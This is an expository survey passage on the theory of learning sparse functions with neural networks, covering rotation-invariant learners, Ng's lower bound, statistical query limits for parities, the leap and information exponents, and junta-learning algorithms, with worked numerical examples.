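Ghorbani and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small images of clothing. On the original images, two-layer networks, their lazy versions and kernel methods had similar accuracy. Adding noise to the high-frequency components made the inputs vary more equally in all directions. The lazy and kernel methods then lost accuracy quickly, while the fully trained networks lost much less.

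### What rotation invariance means

Even a network that learns features may treat all directions in input space alike. A learner is rotation-invariant if applying the same rotation M to every training input and the test input leaves its prediction unchanged. For a randomised learner, the distribution of the prediction must stay the same.

Gradient descent on a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights has this property. Let w be the weight vector of a first-layer unit.

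1. The unit sees the input only through w · x, and (Mw) · (Mx) = w · x. Rotating the inputs and the first-layer weights together therefore changes nothing in the later layers.
2. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is a sum of training inputs, each times a number that depends on w · x and the later layers. Rotated data give a rotated gradient, so after each step the weights are still rotated copies of the original ones.
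3. A Gaussian vector with independent entries of equal variance has the same distribution after any rotation, so the two runs start from the same distribution.

An ell-2 penalty preserves the symmetry because rotations do not change Euclidean length. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows that stochastic gradients and momentum also preserve the symmetry. The depth and width of the network make no difference.

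Rotating the inputs can turn a sparse function into one that depends on every coordinate. For example, a rotation can turn x₁ into (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d. A rotation-invariant learner that succeeds on x₁ for every input distribution must therefore also succeed on the rotated function.

### Ng's theorem

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, turned this observation into a lower bound. For every rotation-invariant learner and every ε below 1/8, there is a problem in which the label is 1 if x₁ ≥ t and 0 otherwise, but the learner needs at least on the order of d/ε samples to reach an error rate of ε with high probability.

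The proof starts from targets that compare θ · x with a threshold, for any direction θ. These functions have VC dimension d + 1, so there are d + 1 points that they can label in every possible way. An adversary puts most of the probability on one of these points and spreads a small multiple of ε over the others. Until the sample includes a good share of the rare points, which takes on the order of d/ε draws, the learner can do no better than chance on the rest. Some direction θ* is therefore hard for this learner. Rotating the inputs so that θ* becomes the first coordinate axis gives a problem where the label depends only on x₁, and the rotation-invariant learner makes exactly as many errors on it as before.

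Replacing the ell-2 penalty with an ell-1 penalty removes the linear dependence on d. Ng proves that logistic regression with an ell-1 penalty, tuned on held-out data, needs a sample size proportional to log d and polynomial in s, 1/ε and the size of the weights. The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the ell-1 bounds for shallow networks.

Ng's hard input distribution can differ from one learner to the next, so the theorem doesn't establish that any single problem is hard for all of them. An older example comes close to showing this. It uses a Hadamard matrix, a d-by-d table of ±1 entries whose rows are orthogonal. Each row is an input, and its label is the entry in one unknown column. A rotation-invariant learner can use only the inner products between inputs, and a new row has inner product zero with every training row. After k training rows, the learner's squared error, averaged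 over the possible columns, is at least 1 − k/d. For d = 1,024, the error is still at least 1/2 after 512 rows, although in the standard construction ten well-chosen rows are enough to identify the column. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) extends this bound to every network with a fully connected input layer that is trained by gradient descent from a rotation-invariant initialization.

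### With more samples than inputs

The Hadamard bound disappears at k = d, and most practical data sets have more samples than inputs. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, show that with noisy labels the disadvantage persists. The label is x₁ plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the n = md inputs are m copies of the rows of a randomly rotated matrix. Every rotation-invariant learner has an expected squared error of at least

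((d − 1)/d) · σ²/(σ² + m).

The bound follows because the learner does equally well on every rotated version of the problem, so it can do no better than the best learner for a target w · x whose direction w is uniformly random. Each entry of w then has variance 1/d, and the data measure it with noise of variance σ²/(md). Combining the two leaves a variance of σ²/(d(σ² + m)) per entry, which sums to σ²/(σ² + m) over the d entries. The factor (d − 1)/d corrects for the fact that w has length exactly 1. The learner's error therefore includes uncertainty about all d weights, even though d − 1 of them are zero in the original problem.

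Warmuth and colleagues compare rotation-invariant learners with a learner that changes each weight at a rate that grows with the weight's current size. The relevant weight soon outgrows the others, which fit only noise and stay close to zero. For d = 1,024, σ² = 1 and m = 120 (122,880 samples), the lower bound on the error of rotation-invariant learners is 0.0083. After 128 steps, the other learner has an error of at most 0.0012 with probability 99.9%. It has to stop early because with more steps it would fit the noise too.

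Gradient descent behaves similarly if we write each weight as a product w_i = u_i v_i and train u_i and v_i separately. Warmuth and colleagues call this model a spindly network. It can represent the same functions as before, and only the path of training changes.

The newest result of this kind needs no added noise. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies logistic regression, in which the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)) and w has s nonzero entries. If the learner saw these probabilities, d linearly independent examples would determine w exactly. With sampled labels and Gaussian inputs, every rotation-invariant learner has excess risk of at least order (d − 1)/n, while the spindly version reaches order (s log d)/n. For d = 1,000, s = 3 and n = 10,000, these are about 0.1 and 0.002, ignoring constants.

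Both lower bounds require inputs whose distribution does not change under rotation. If the relevant coordinate had twice the scale of the others, a rotation-invariant learner could find it by picking the direction of greatest variance.

### A quadratic gap for sums of single-coordinate terms

For Gaussian inputs, Li and colleagues consider targets of the form

α₁x₁² + … + α_dx_d²,

a sum of terms that each use one coordinate. A two-layer convolutional network can learn the d coefficients from d exact labels. A rotation mixes the coordinates and turns the sum into a general quadratic form with products x_ix_j, which has d(d + 1)/2 coefficients. A rotation-invariant learner has to be able to learn all of these forms. To bring the squared error down to a fraction ε of the label's mean square, it needs at least

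(d(d + 3)/2)(1 − ε) − 1

samples. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1 that is 4,634, compared with 100.

They also found a single classification problem that is hard for every rotation-invariant learner, whereas Ng's argument does not provide one problem that is hard for all of them. The label indicates whether the first half of a Gaussian input has a larger sum of squares than the second half. Rotation-invariant learners need on the order of d² samples, while a convolutional network needs a number that does not depend on d. In their experiments, convolutional networks did better than fully connected ones on a similar task with real images, where the label compares two colour channels.

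### Symmetry and the number of training steps

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, measure the cost of a symmetry in training steps. They give gradient descent exact averages over the input distribution, clip the network's gradients at length R, and add Gaussian noise of size τ to each step of size η. For a group of symmetries G, the alignment of a target f is

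A = sup_h E_g ⟨f∘g, h⟩²,

where g is a random element of G and h is any function with mean square 1. A small alignment means that no single function correlates with many transformed copies of the target. If training respects the symmetry, the probability that k steps improve the squared error by ε over predicting zero is at most

ηR√(kA)/(2τ) + A/ε.

If G permutes the coordinates and f is a parity of s coordinates, the copies of f are the C(d, s) parities of that size. The dimension bound for a single feature then gives A = 1/C(d, s). For d = 100, s = 3, ηR = τ and ε = 0.1, training for 1,617 steps succeeds with probability at most about 5%. For s = 10, the same 5% limit holds for about 170 billion steps. The bound becomes vacuous as the noise level τ goes to zero, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà name this dependence on noise as a limitation.

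Requiring a learner to be invariant to reordering the coordinates is a much weaker constraint than requiring rotation invariance, and it adds few samples when the target is sparse. Exhaustive search over triples of coordinates is also invariant to reordering, and it needs only about log C(d, s) labels, with s = 3. The bound of Abbe and Boix-Adserà therefore concerns the computation needed to find the coordinates.

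### Which changes break the symmetry

The table lists changes to plain gradient descent on a fully connected network, with the symmetries that can remain.

| Change | Remaining symmetry | Consequence for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ell-1 penalty | Reordering, sign flips | Order log d samples for sparse logistic regression |
| Weights written as u_i v_i | Reordering | Error of order s log d/n |
| Adam or AdaGrad | Reordering, sign flips | No guaranteed gain on sparse targets |
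| Convolutional layers | Shifts | Gain if the target has local or repeated structure |
| Sparse initial weights | Reordering, sign flips | Some units start with few inputs |

Training must break rotation invariance to get the faster rates, but breaking it can also move training away from the sparse target. AdaGrad divides each coordinate's step by the accumulated size of its past gradients. This slows down the relevant coordinate, which has large gradients, and speeds up the irrelevant ones. Warmuth and colleagues solved for AdaGrad's path in their linear problem and found that it bends away from the sparse target, with AdaGrad fitting the noise first. They report the same tendency for Adam.

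Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that a two-layer network can efficiently learn the full parity, which is the product of all d entries, if each first-layer weight starts at zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise at +1 or −1. They also prove that noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks of any depth with symmetric initial weights can efficiently beat a prediction of zero only if the target correlates noticeably with a parity of very few or nearly all entries.

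### Uninformative inputs in experiments and tables

Ng trained logistic regression on 100 synthetic examples with one or three relevant inputs and up to 1,000 inputs in total. As the total number of inputs grew, the error stayed low with an ell-1 penalty but rose quickly towards 50%, the rate of random guessing, with an ell-2 penalty.

Warmuth and colleagues doubled the number of inputs in Fashion-MNIST by adding pixels of pure noise. Without the noise, a fully connected network and a version with a spindly input layer both reached 85% accuracy. With the noise, the spindly version stayed at 85%, but the fully connected network fell to 71%. The fully connected network's weights on the noise pixels were almost as large as its weights on the image pixels.

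Tables of measurements, such as medical or financial records, are a natural test of this effect because each column has its own meaning and many columns may be irrelevant. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared networks with tree-based models on 45 data sets at training sizes of about 10,000. The trees, which split on one column at a time, were more accurate. Removing uninformative columns narrowed their lead over a standard fully connected network, and adding such columns widened it. When they rotated the inputs at random, the network's accuracy barely changed, but the trees' accuracy fell so much that the ranking reversed. The original columns therefore carry information that rotation-invariant training does not use.

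*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) found that deep networks had since caught up with boosted trees when given enough time for tuning and ensembling, and that pretrained models did best on smaller data sets. One such model is TabPFN, a transformer that Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained on synthetic tables. Their paper, *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), reports that adding uninformative columns reduced the accuracy of an ordinary fully connected network but not that of TabPFN. Unlike the ordinary network, TabPFN is not rotation-invariant, because it gives every cell of the table its own representation. But it also differs in its pretraining, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

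## How many samples and steps does gradient training need?

A network that changes its features during training can avoid the bound on fixed features, but training must still use gradients to find which inputs matter. For the parity x₄x₁₇x₆₀ on 100 random ±1 inputs, 40 examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right triple. Gradient descent on fresh examples needs on the order of 10,000, and this number grows quickly with s, the number of relevant inputs.

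### What a gradient reveals about a parity

Consider one hidden unit σ(w · x) with a smooth activation σ and all weights equal to 1/√d. With squared loss, and ignoring the output weight, the label y enters the gradient for the weight w_i only through the average of

y · x_i · σ′(w · x).

For i = 4, the two factors of x₄ cancel, leaving the average of x₁₇x₆₀σ′(w · x). The average of σ′(w · x) times several different entries is roughly a constant times the product of the weights on those entries. Here that product is w₁₇w₆₀ = 1/d. For an irrelevant input such as x₅, nothing cancels, so the product has four weights and equals 1/d². With d = 100, the gradient is about 0.01 for the relevant inputs and 0.0001 for the others.

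Averaging over n examples instead of the whole distribution adds an error of about 1/√n, so the relevant inputs stand out only when n reaches about 10,000. For a parity of s entries, the signal is of order d^(−(s−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of d^(s−1) examples, or about 10¹⁸ when d = 100 and s = 10.

### The statistical query bound

A better choice of weights or activation cannot remove this difficulty as long as the learner receives only approximate averages. A statistical query learner submits a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the data, with an error of up to τ, called the tolerance. An adversary may choose any error within this tolerance.

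When the label y is ±1, every query is the sum of a part that does not involve y and a part b(x) · y, where b also lies between −1 and 1. Only the average of b(x) · y depends on the target. As in the proof for fixed features, the squared correlations of b with all C(d, s) parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities have a correlation of size τ or more with b. For every other parity, zero is an acceptable answer for the average of b(x) · y.

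Suppose every query gets this answer. After q queries the learner has ruled out at most q/τ² parities, and it cannot identify the target while two or more remain. It therefore needs

q ≥ τ² (C(d, s) − 1)

queries. For d = 100, s = 3 and τ = 0.1 that is 1,617 queries.

An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n. If we set τ to this value, the bound requires the number of queries times the number of examples to be at least about C(d, s). The gradient of the single unit above amounts to 100 queries, one for each weight, and needs about 10,000 examples. The product is a million, compared with C(100, 3) = 161,700, so up to constants this simple method is about as good as any that uses only averages.

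If s is unknown, there are 2^d possible parities, and the bound is exponential in d. Michael Kearns proved in the 1990s that statistical queries cannot learn parities efficiently. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, point out that the theorem applies to full-batch gradient descent, since each of its gradients is an average over the data. They also studied tree-shaped networks that multiply their inputs together, in which every local minimum of minimum norm is a global minimum, even for parity. Training can still stall at saddle points. For a parity of d inputs, the loss around one such saddle starts to fall only at order d/2 or higher in the distance moved. With 100 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 from that saddle lowers the loss by on the order of 10⁻⁵⁰.

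### Why small batches are not strictly covered

When stochastic gradient descent uses one example x per step, the gradient for a hidden unit is a number times x, so the update contains the example itself. The gradient's deviation from the average gradient depends on the data rather than being chosen adversarially, and it may carry information about the target.

Abbe and Sandon used this in 2020 to show that small-batch training can learn parities efficiently on a network built to emulate another algorithm. The statistical query bound therefore cannot hold for every network trained with small batches. It does carry over to minibatches if one limits gradient precision and batch size. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) leaves open whether the bound holds for ordinary training on single examples. *Learning single-index models via harmonic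 decomposition* (2025) notes that in practice the bound still often predicts correctly which problems efficient algorithms can solve.

### The leap of a target

Many sparse functions are much easier to learn than parities because they contain lower-order terms that help identify some of the relevant coordinates. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a quantity called the leap. They write the target as a sum of products of ±1 entries, add the products one at a time, and count the new coordinates in each. The leap is the largest of these counts, using the order that makes that largest count as small as possible.

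The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1 because each term adds one new coordinate, while the single product x₁x₂x₃ has leap 3. Both depend on the same three inputs, and exhaustive search needs a similar number of examples for each. Gradient training treats them differently because the weights can grow one after another on the first target. The term x₁ gives w₁ a gradient of constant size. Once w₁ is large, and no longer of order 1/√d, the term x₁x₂ gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₁. Then w₃ grows in the same way.

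Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online training, which uses a fresh example at every step, takes on the order of

d^(max(leap − 1, 1))

steps, up to logarithms. The table gives this number for d = 100 and three targets that depend on six inputs, ignoring constants.

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹⁰ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 100 |

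The extra term in the second target reduces the training needed by a factor of a million. A kernel method would need on the order of 10¹² examples for all three targets.

Only part of this is proved. In 2022 the same three researchers showed that very wide two-layer networks learn leap-1 functions in a number of steps on the order of d, except for a negligible set of coefficients, and that higher leaps take longer. The 2023 upper bound for higher leaps covers Gaussian inputs and certain nested sums of products. It applies to a method that trains the two layers separately and repeatedly projects the weights back to a bounded size. The lower bound applies to learners that use only correlational queries, which return averages of the form φ(x) · y. Any such learner needs on the order of d^leap queries for ±1 inputs. For Gaussian inputs, the researchers prove a lower bound of only d^(leap/2).

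Abbe and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer network, both layers at once, with 300 hidden units on 100 inputs. The target was

x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄,

which has leap 5. The error fell in four sudden drops separated by long plateaus. The network found the first term after roughly d steps, the second and third after about d³ each and the last after about d⁴, or 10⁸ steps. The product of all 14 entries alone would have leap 14, and the formula would give 10²⁶ steps.

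The theory treats s, the number of relevant inputs, as a constant. When s is large, a small leap no longer guarantees easy learning. For example, suppose the target is a weighted sum of 50 relevant inputs plus the product of 25 of them. Training can identify the relevant inputs from the weighted sum almost at once, so the leap is 1. But the network must still learn to express the product of 25 inputs, which may be very slow with ordinary training even after the relevant inputs are identified.

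### Changing the loss

These requirements are partly due to the squared loss, because the label y enters its gradient only as a factor. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) studies queries that return the gradient of a chosen loss for any model. These queries are exactly as powerful as correlational queries under the squared loss, and as powerful as unrestricted statistical queries under the absolute loss |f(x) − y|.

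For example, let the target be x₁x₂x₃x₄ plus the four products of three of these entries. The leap is 3, since the label has no correlation with any single entry or pair. The gradient of the absolute loss, however, depends on the label through the sign of f(x) − y, which is minus the sign of y if the network starts by predicting zero. Over the 16 possible values of the four entries, the average of x₁ times the sign of y is −1/8, and by symmetry the same is true for the other three entries. A network trained with the absolute loss can therefore detect all four relevant entries separately, however large d is.

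Changing the loss does not help in learning a parity, because the label takes only two values and every function of it is therefore linear in the label.

### Information and generative exponents

For Gaussian inputs, a similar theory covers targets that depend on a few directions instead of a few coordinates. If there is only one direction, given by a unit vector θ, the target is a function of z = θ · x, which may involve all d inputs. The target's information exponent (IE) is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the target correlates with the k-th Hermite polynomial in z. The Hermite polynomials are the orthogonal polynomials for a Gaussian variable, and up to scaling those for k = 1, 2 and 3 are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z.

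A random starting direction has an overlap of about 1/√d with θ, and the useful part of the gradient is proportional to this overlap raised to the power IE − 1. Comparing signal and noise as for parities, online training takes on the order of d^(max(IE − 1, 1)) steps. Methods that use only correlational queries need at least on the order of d^(IE/2) samples, if each average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n.

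A learner that transforms the labels can do better. For example, the target y = z³ − 3z has an information exponent of 3. The average of y · z is 3 − 3 = 0, so the label does not correlate with z, but the average of y³ · z is 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324. A learner that cubes the labels first can therefore find θ as easily as in linear regression. The generative exponent (GE) is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce, and it is 1 for this target. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding bound of order d^(max(GE/2, 1)) samples for unrestricted statistical queries.

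The table compares the three rates for d = 1,000, without constants or logarithms. About d samples are necessary for any method.

| Target | IE | GE | Online training | Correlational queries | All statistical queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 10⁶ | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 1,000 |
| z² · exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |

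Every polynomial has a generative exponent of at most 2, so the last column lists only about d samples for polynomials. No transformation of the labels helps with the target in the last row. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes targets with a generative exponent above 2 as having a genuine gap between what the data determine and what efficient methods can find. For targets that depend on several directions, the corresponding quantity is the generative leap exponent. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) reports that networks can learn generic targets of this kind with nearly the fewest samples possible.

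### A direct bound for one example per step

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, prove the online rate as a lower bound for plain stochastic gradient descent, without assuming any artificial noise. After T steps of size η, the weights of a hidden unit are

w₀ − η (a₁x₁ + … + a_Tx_T),

where x_t is the t-th example and a_t is a number that depends on the loss. If the a_t were constants, this would be a random walk. It would move a distance of order √T along any given direction and √(dT) overall, so the share of the weights along θ would stay near 1/√d. The gradient also contains a steady pull towards θ, of order d^(−(IE−1)/2) per step. The pull adds up in proportion to T and overtakes the random movement of √T only when T is of order d^(IE − 1).

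In real training the a_t depend on the examples and on all earlier steps. Most of the proof shows that the comparison with a random walk still holds unless a few rare, very large gradients dominate. Barzilai and Shamir can rule out such gradients dominating for two-layer networks. For deep networks they have to assume that this does not happen, and the width must also be small compared with d. Their concrete results use Gaussian inputs, a loss that rewards only the correlation between output and label, and steps that are not too large. The results do not cover repeated use of the same examples.

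A product of s bounded, mean-zero functions, each depending on a different unknown direction, has information exponent s. Training then takes on the order of d^(s − 1) steps for s ≥ 2, the same exponent as for sparse parities.

The information exponent can also be misleadingly small. The target sin(u · x), with u of length √d, has an information exponent of 1, but its correlation with the right direction is √d · e^(−d/2), or about 2 × 10⁻²¹ for d = 100. Barzilai and Shamir prove that for large enough d, a two-layer network of polynomial width makes almost no progress on this target within exp(d^(1/3)) steps, even if its hidden units are sine functions.

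### Using the same data twice

Repeated passes over the same examples can transform the labels automatically. Start a hidden unit at w = 0 and train it on one example (x, y). Keeping only the part of the gradient that contains the label, the first step sets w to ησ′(0)y · x. On the same example, the second gradient is then

y · σ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖² y) · x.

Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size of order 1/d makes the argument of σ′ a constant times y. The gradient then contains a nonlinear function of the label, including powers such as y² and y³, even though the loss is still squared error. If the second step used a fresh example x′, w · x′ would be only of order 1/√d and the effect would almost vanish.

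Using this mechanism, Lee and colleagues prove that a two-layer network learns any polynomial of one direction from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the degree. For other targets, the network needs order d^(max(GE − 1, 1)) samples. This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that training with repeated passes would still need about d^(IE/2) samples. The proof applies to networks whose layers are trained separately and whose activations are specially chosen polynomials.

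The experiment used a more ordinary network with 1,024 ReLU units and the target z³ − 3z, scaled to variance 1. One version used eight fresh examples at every step, and the other took 16,384 steps on a single fixed data set. Averaged over ten runs, the version with the fixed data set reached a low test error with a number of samples roughly proportional to d. The version with fresh examples did not find the direction even when the number of samples was on the order of d².

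For a generative exponent above 2, d^(GE − 1) is still larger than the statistical query limit of d^(GE/2). Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) close this gap in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* They average the gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of each hidden unit. Much of the noise cancels because the copies point in nearly orthogonal directions, while the component towards θ remains. On the target z² · exp(−z²), the number of samples in their experiment grew about as d², as predicted, instead of d³.

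The method uses on the order of d^((GE + 1)/2) copies per unit, where GE is the generative exponent. For d = 1,000 and GE = 4, that is about 30 million copies, so saving samples requires a very wide network or an equivalent amount of computation. The method also requires knowing GE in advance.

### Directions with few nonzero entries

So far the direction θ could involve every input. Chen and colleagues also consider a θ with only s nonzero entries, which brings the theory back to sparse functions. For s well below √d, they show that a network can find θ from about

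s^GE

samples, and they prove a matching lower bound for statistical queries, both up to powers of logarithms. Without the restriction to such queries, the lower limit is of order s log(d/s). For larger s the query bound returns to d^(GE/2).

The proof has to work around the fact that small sets rarely overlap. With d = 10⁶ and s = 100, two random sets of 100 inputs share an input only about 1% of the time, so most random perturbations miss all the relevant inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore use d hidden units and assign one input to each. Every perturbed copy of a unit includes its assigned input, so the 100 units assigned a relevant input are guaranteed an overlap. The algorithm then keeps the s largest entries of each averaged gradient and copies the strongest result to all the units.

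With these values and a generative exponent of 4, the sparse formula gives 10⁸ samples, compared with 10¹² for a direction that may involve all inputs and about 900 for the information limit. But with its logarithms included, the theorem requires (s ln³ s)⁴ · ln d samples, ignoring constants, which is about 10¹⁷. At this size, the guarantee is weaker than the one for a general direction, and the lower bound is trivial because of its own logarithms. The result establishes how the number of samples needed grows for very large problems, but it provides little information about a problem with a million inputs.

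*Pruning is Optimal for Learning Sparse Features in High-Dimensions* (2024) proves a related lower bound for correlational queries. It also shows that networks can exploit sparsity by removing connections during training, and that the number of samples they need depends on the information exponent.

### Trading width for precision and time

Experiments began to match this theory in 2022, when Barak and co-authors trained networks on sparse parities. Performance stayed flat for a long time and then improved abruptly. During the plateau, gradient descent was slowly amplifying the relevant weights, using the gap between the gradients of order d^(−(s−1)/2) and d^(−(s+1)/2). Barak and co-authors also proved that, for fixed s, a network whose width does not depend on d can learn a sparse parity in polynomial time. Edelman and co-authors added in 2023 that extra width works as a parallel search,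 because having more hidden units makes it more likely that one of them starts out well placed.

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, turn this into a trade-off. In their model, every entry of the gradient has an error of up to τ, and the learner cannot change the first layer if all reported gradients are zero. They measure a network by its effective width R, the number of dimensions needed to approximate the outputs of all its hidden units closely. A thousand nearly identical units therefore count for very little. For sparse parities and non-negative initial weights, they find that the target becomes visible when

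n · R is of order d^(s − 1),

up to logarithms, if τ is about 1/√n. For d = 100 and s = 3 the product is 10,000, so a handful of units needs about 10,000 examples, while an effective width of 100 needs only about 100. A network that already knows the parity can represent it with a number of units proportional to s. Finding a target can therefore require a much wider network than storing it.

Each unit in their wide networks reads a pool of r inputs instead of all d. If a pool contains all the relevant inputs but one, the missing input has a gradient of order r^(−(s−1)/2). For r = 10 and s = 3 that is about 0.1, ten times the gradient for a unit that reads all 100 inputs. But the pools must cover every set of s − 1 inputs, which takes on the order of (d/r)^(s − 1) · log d units, or about 460 here.

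Singh and colleagues report that their experiments support the predicted growth with d. Unlike ordinary network training, the construction recovers the parity in a single round by comparing gradients with a threshold. They also found that the benefit of width is limited, because once the width R exceeds n, the output layer may fit the training labels before the first layer has found the relevant inputs. The network then needs further regularisation to do well on new data.

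### Biased inputs and random walks

The lower bounds for parity assume that the inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. A small change in the data can make parity no longer hard to learn.

Suppose each entry is still independent but has mean 1/2. The covariance between x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ is then (1 − 1/4) · (1/2)² ≈ 0.19, while the covariance with an irrelevant input is still zero. Each relevant input can therefore be detected separately, and the number of examples needed no longer includes the factor d^(s − 1). *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) shows that if the biases are random, most sparse functions of ±1 inputs have leap 1, and a two-layer network can learn them with samples and time linear in d.

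The order of the examples can also help, even if each example is uniformly random. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026) consider inputs generated by a random walk that, at each step, either stays where it is or flips one randomly chosen entry. If the target is a parity, the label changes exactly when the flipped entry is relevant. With d = 100 and s = 3, it takes an average of 100 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 183, flips for all three relevant entries to change.

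A network can extract this information if the loss compares changes instead of values. Cornacchia and colleagues first train the hidden layer on the squared difference between the change in the label and the change in the network's output from one example to the next. They then fix the hidden layer and train the output layer with the usual squared loss. For any fixed s, the procedure needs a number of examples proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any function of s bits, including parities, if flipping each relevant bit changes the output often enough.

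The constants grow exponentially with s, as they must for arbitrary functions of s bits. The length of the second phase also grows with the inverse 18th power of the allowed failure probability. For a failure probability near 10%, that is a factor of about 10¹⁸, so the theorem's numbers don't predict practical training times.

Correlated examples do not help every training method. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that noisy gradient descent with large batches and a standard convex loss, computed on each example separately, faces much the same barrier as with independent data. Averaging over a large batch discards the order of the examples. Their bound does not apply to small batches, and in their experiments small-batch training with squared loss sometimes benefited from examples drawn from a random walk.

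### Inputs that come in clusters

In many data sets, the inputs are noisy copies of a few hidden quantities. For instance, large groups of genes may respond together to the same biological process. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) models this with N hidden ±1 variables and d observed inputs grouped into N clusters. Each input is its cluster's hidden variable multiplied by random noise with a nonzero mean. The label can be any function of the hidden variables.

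In one example, d = 999 inputs are split into three equal clusters, each with a hidden variable equal to ±1. Each input copies its cluster's hidden variable, but the sign is flipped with probability 0.3. The label is the product of the three hidden variables, so it is a parity of those variables, but no single input is essential for predicting it. A hidden unit with random weights of size 1/√d adds up the contributions of 333 inputs for each hidden variable. Each input has a correlation of 0.4 with its hidden variable, so the total contribution is typically about 0.4 · √(333/999) = 0.23, and it stays the same if the clusters grow in proportion to d. In a sparse parity, the corresponding number is the weight on one input, 1/√999 = 0.03, which shrinks as d grows.

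Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that for a fixed number of hidden variables, N, the number of examples needed for training grows only as log² d. The theorem assumes that no cluster has a much weaker signal than the others and that the total signal grows in proportion to d. It applies to training that takes a single gradient step on the first layer before training the second, using a polynomial activation of degree at least 2^N, which is 8 for three hidden variables and 1,024 for ten. In experiments on synthetic and real data, they instead trained both layers together with ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

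## Could a faster algorithm find the relevant coordinates?

Trying every possible set of relevant coordinates takes few examples but a lot of time. Suppose there are 1,000 coordinates, each a random ±1, and the target is the product of the s relevant ones. The search needs about 35 examples when s = 3 and only about 85 when s = 10. But the number of sets to check grows from 166,167,000 to about 2.6 × 10²³. A computer that checks a billion sets per second would finish in a sixth of a second for s = 3 and in eight million years for s = 10.

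The support-counting bound applies only to the number of samples needed, and the statistical query bounds apply only to learners that use only averages over examples. Neither rules out a much faster algorithm that combines individual examples exactly.

### Solving equations

Gaussian elimination can quickly find the relevant coordinates of a parity if the labels contain no noise. Writing 0 for +1 and 1 for −1 turns the parity into a sum modulo 2, so each example gives a linear equation, as in the earlier case of long parities. For d = 1,000, elimination needs about 1,010 equations and solves them in about a billion steps, whatever s is. For s = 10, it needs twelve times as many examples as exhaustive search, but takes a second of computing instead of eight million years.

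In *Learning Juntas*, Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003) extended this idea to arbitrary functions of s bits, with uniformly random inputs and no noise. Their algorithm finds one relevant bit at a time, splits the examples by the value of that bit, and repeats the search on each part, for at most s · 2^s rounds. It tries two methods to find a relevant bit.

One method computes the correlation between the label and each product of up to t entries, with the label and entries written as ±1. If a correlation is nonzero, every entry in that product is relevant. Checking all the products takes time of order d^t.

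The other method solves linear equations. Every function of bits can be written as a polynomial modulo 2. If the polynomial has degree at most r, the learner can treat each product of up to r bits as a new input and look for a parity of these inputs. There are about d^r such products, so solving the equations takes time d^(ωr), where N^ω is the time it takes to multiply two N-by-N matrices. The best known value of ω was just below 2.376.

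For example, let the label be

x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + … + x₁₀ modulo 2,

with 1,000 inputs in total. The shortest product that correlates with this label has eight entries, and there are 2.4 × 10¹⁹ products of that length. But the degree is two, so the equations have only 500,500 unknowns, and about 1.2 million examples determine them. The saving in time costs samples, because the number of examples now grows like d² instead of log d.

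Mossel and colleagues prove that at least one of the methods is always reasonably fast. Suppose the label is 0 and 1 equally often and does not correlate with any product of fewer than t entries. Multiplying the label by the product of all s relevant entries turns each product of k entries into the product of the other s − k, because the square of each entry is 1. The new function therefore contains only products of at most s − t entries, so its degree modulo 2 is at most s − t. Undoing the multiplication adds x₁ + … + x_s, which has degree 1, so the degree of the label is also at most s − t, or 1 if the label is a parity. If the label takes one value more often than the other, it always correlates with some product of at most 2s/3 entries.

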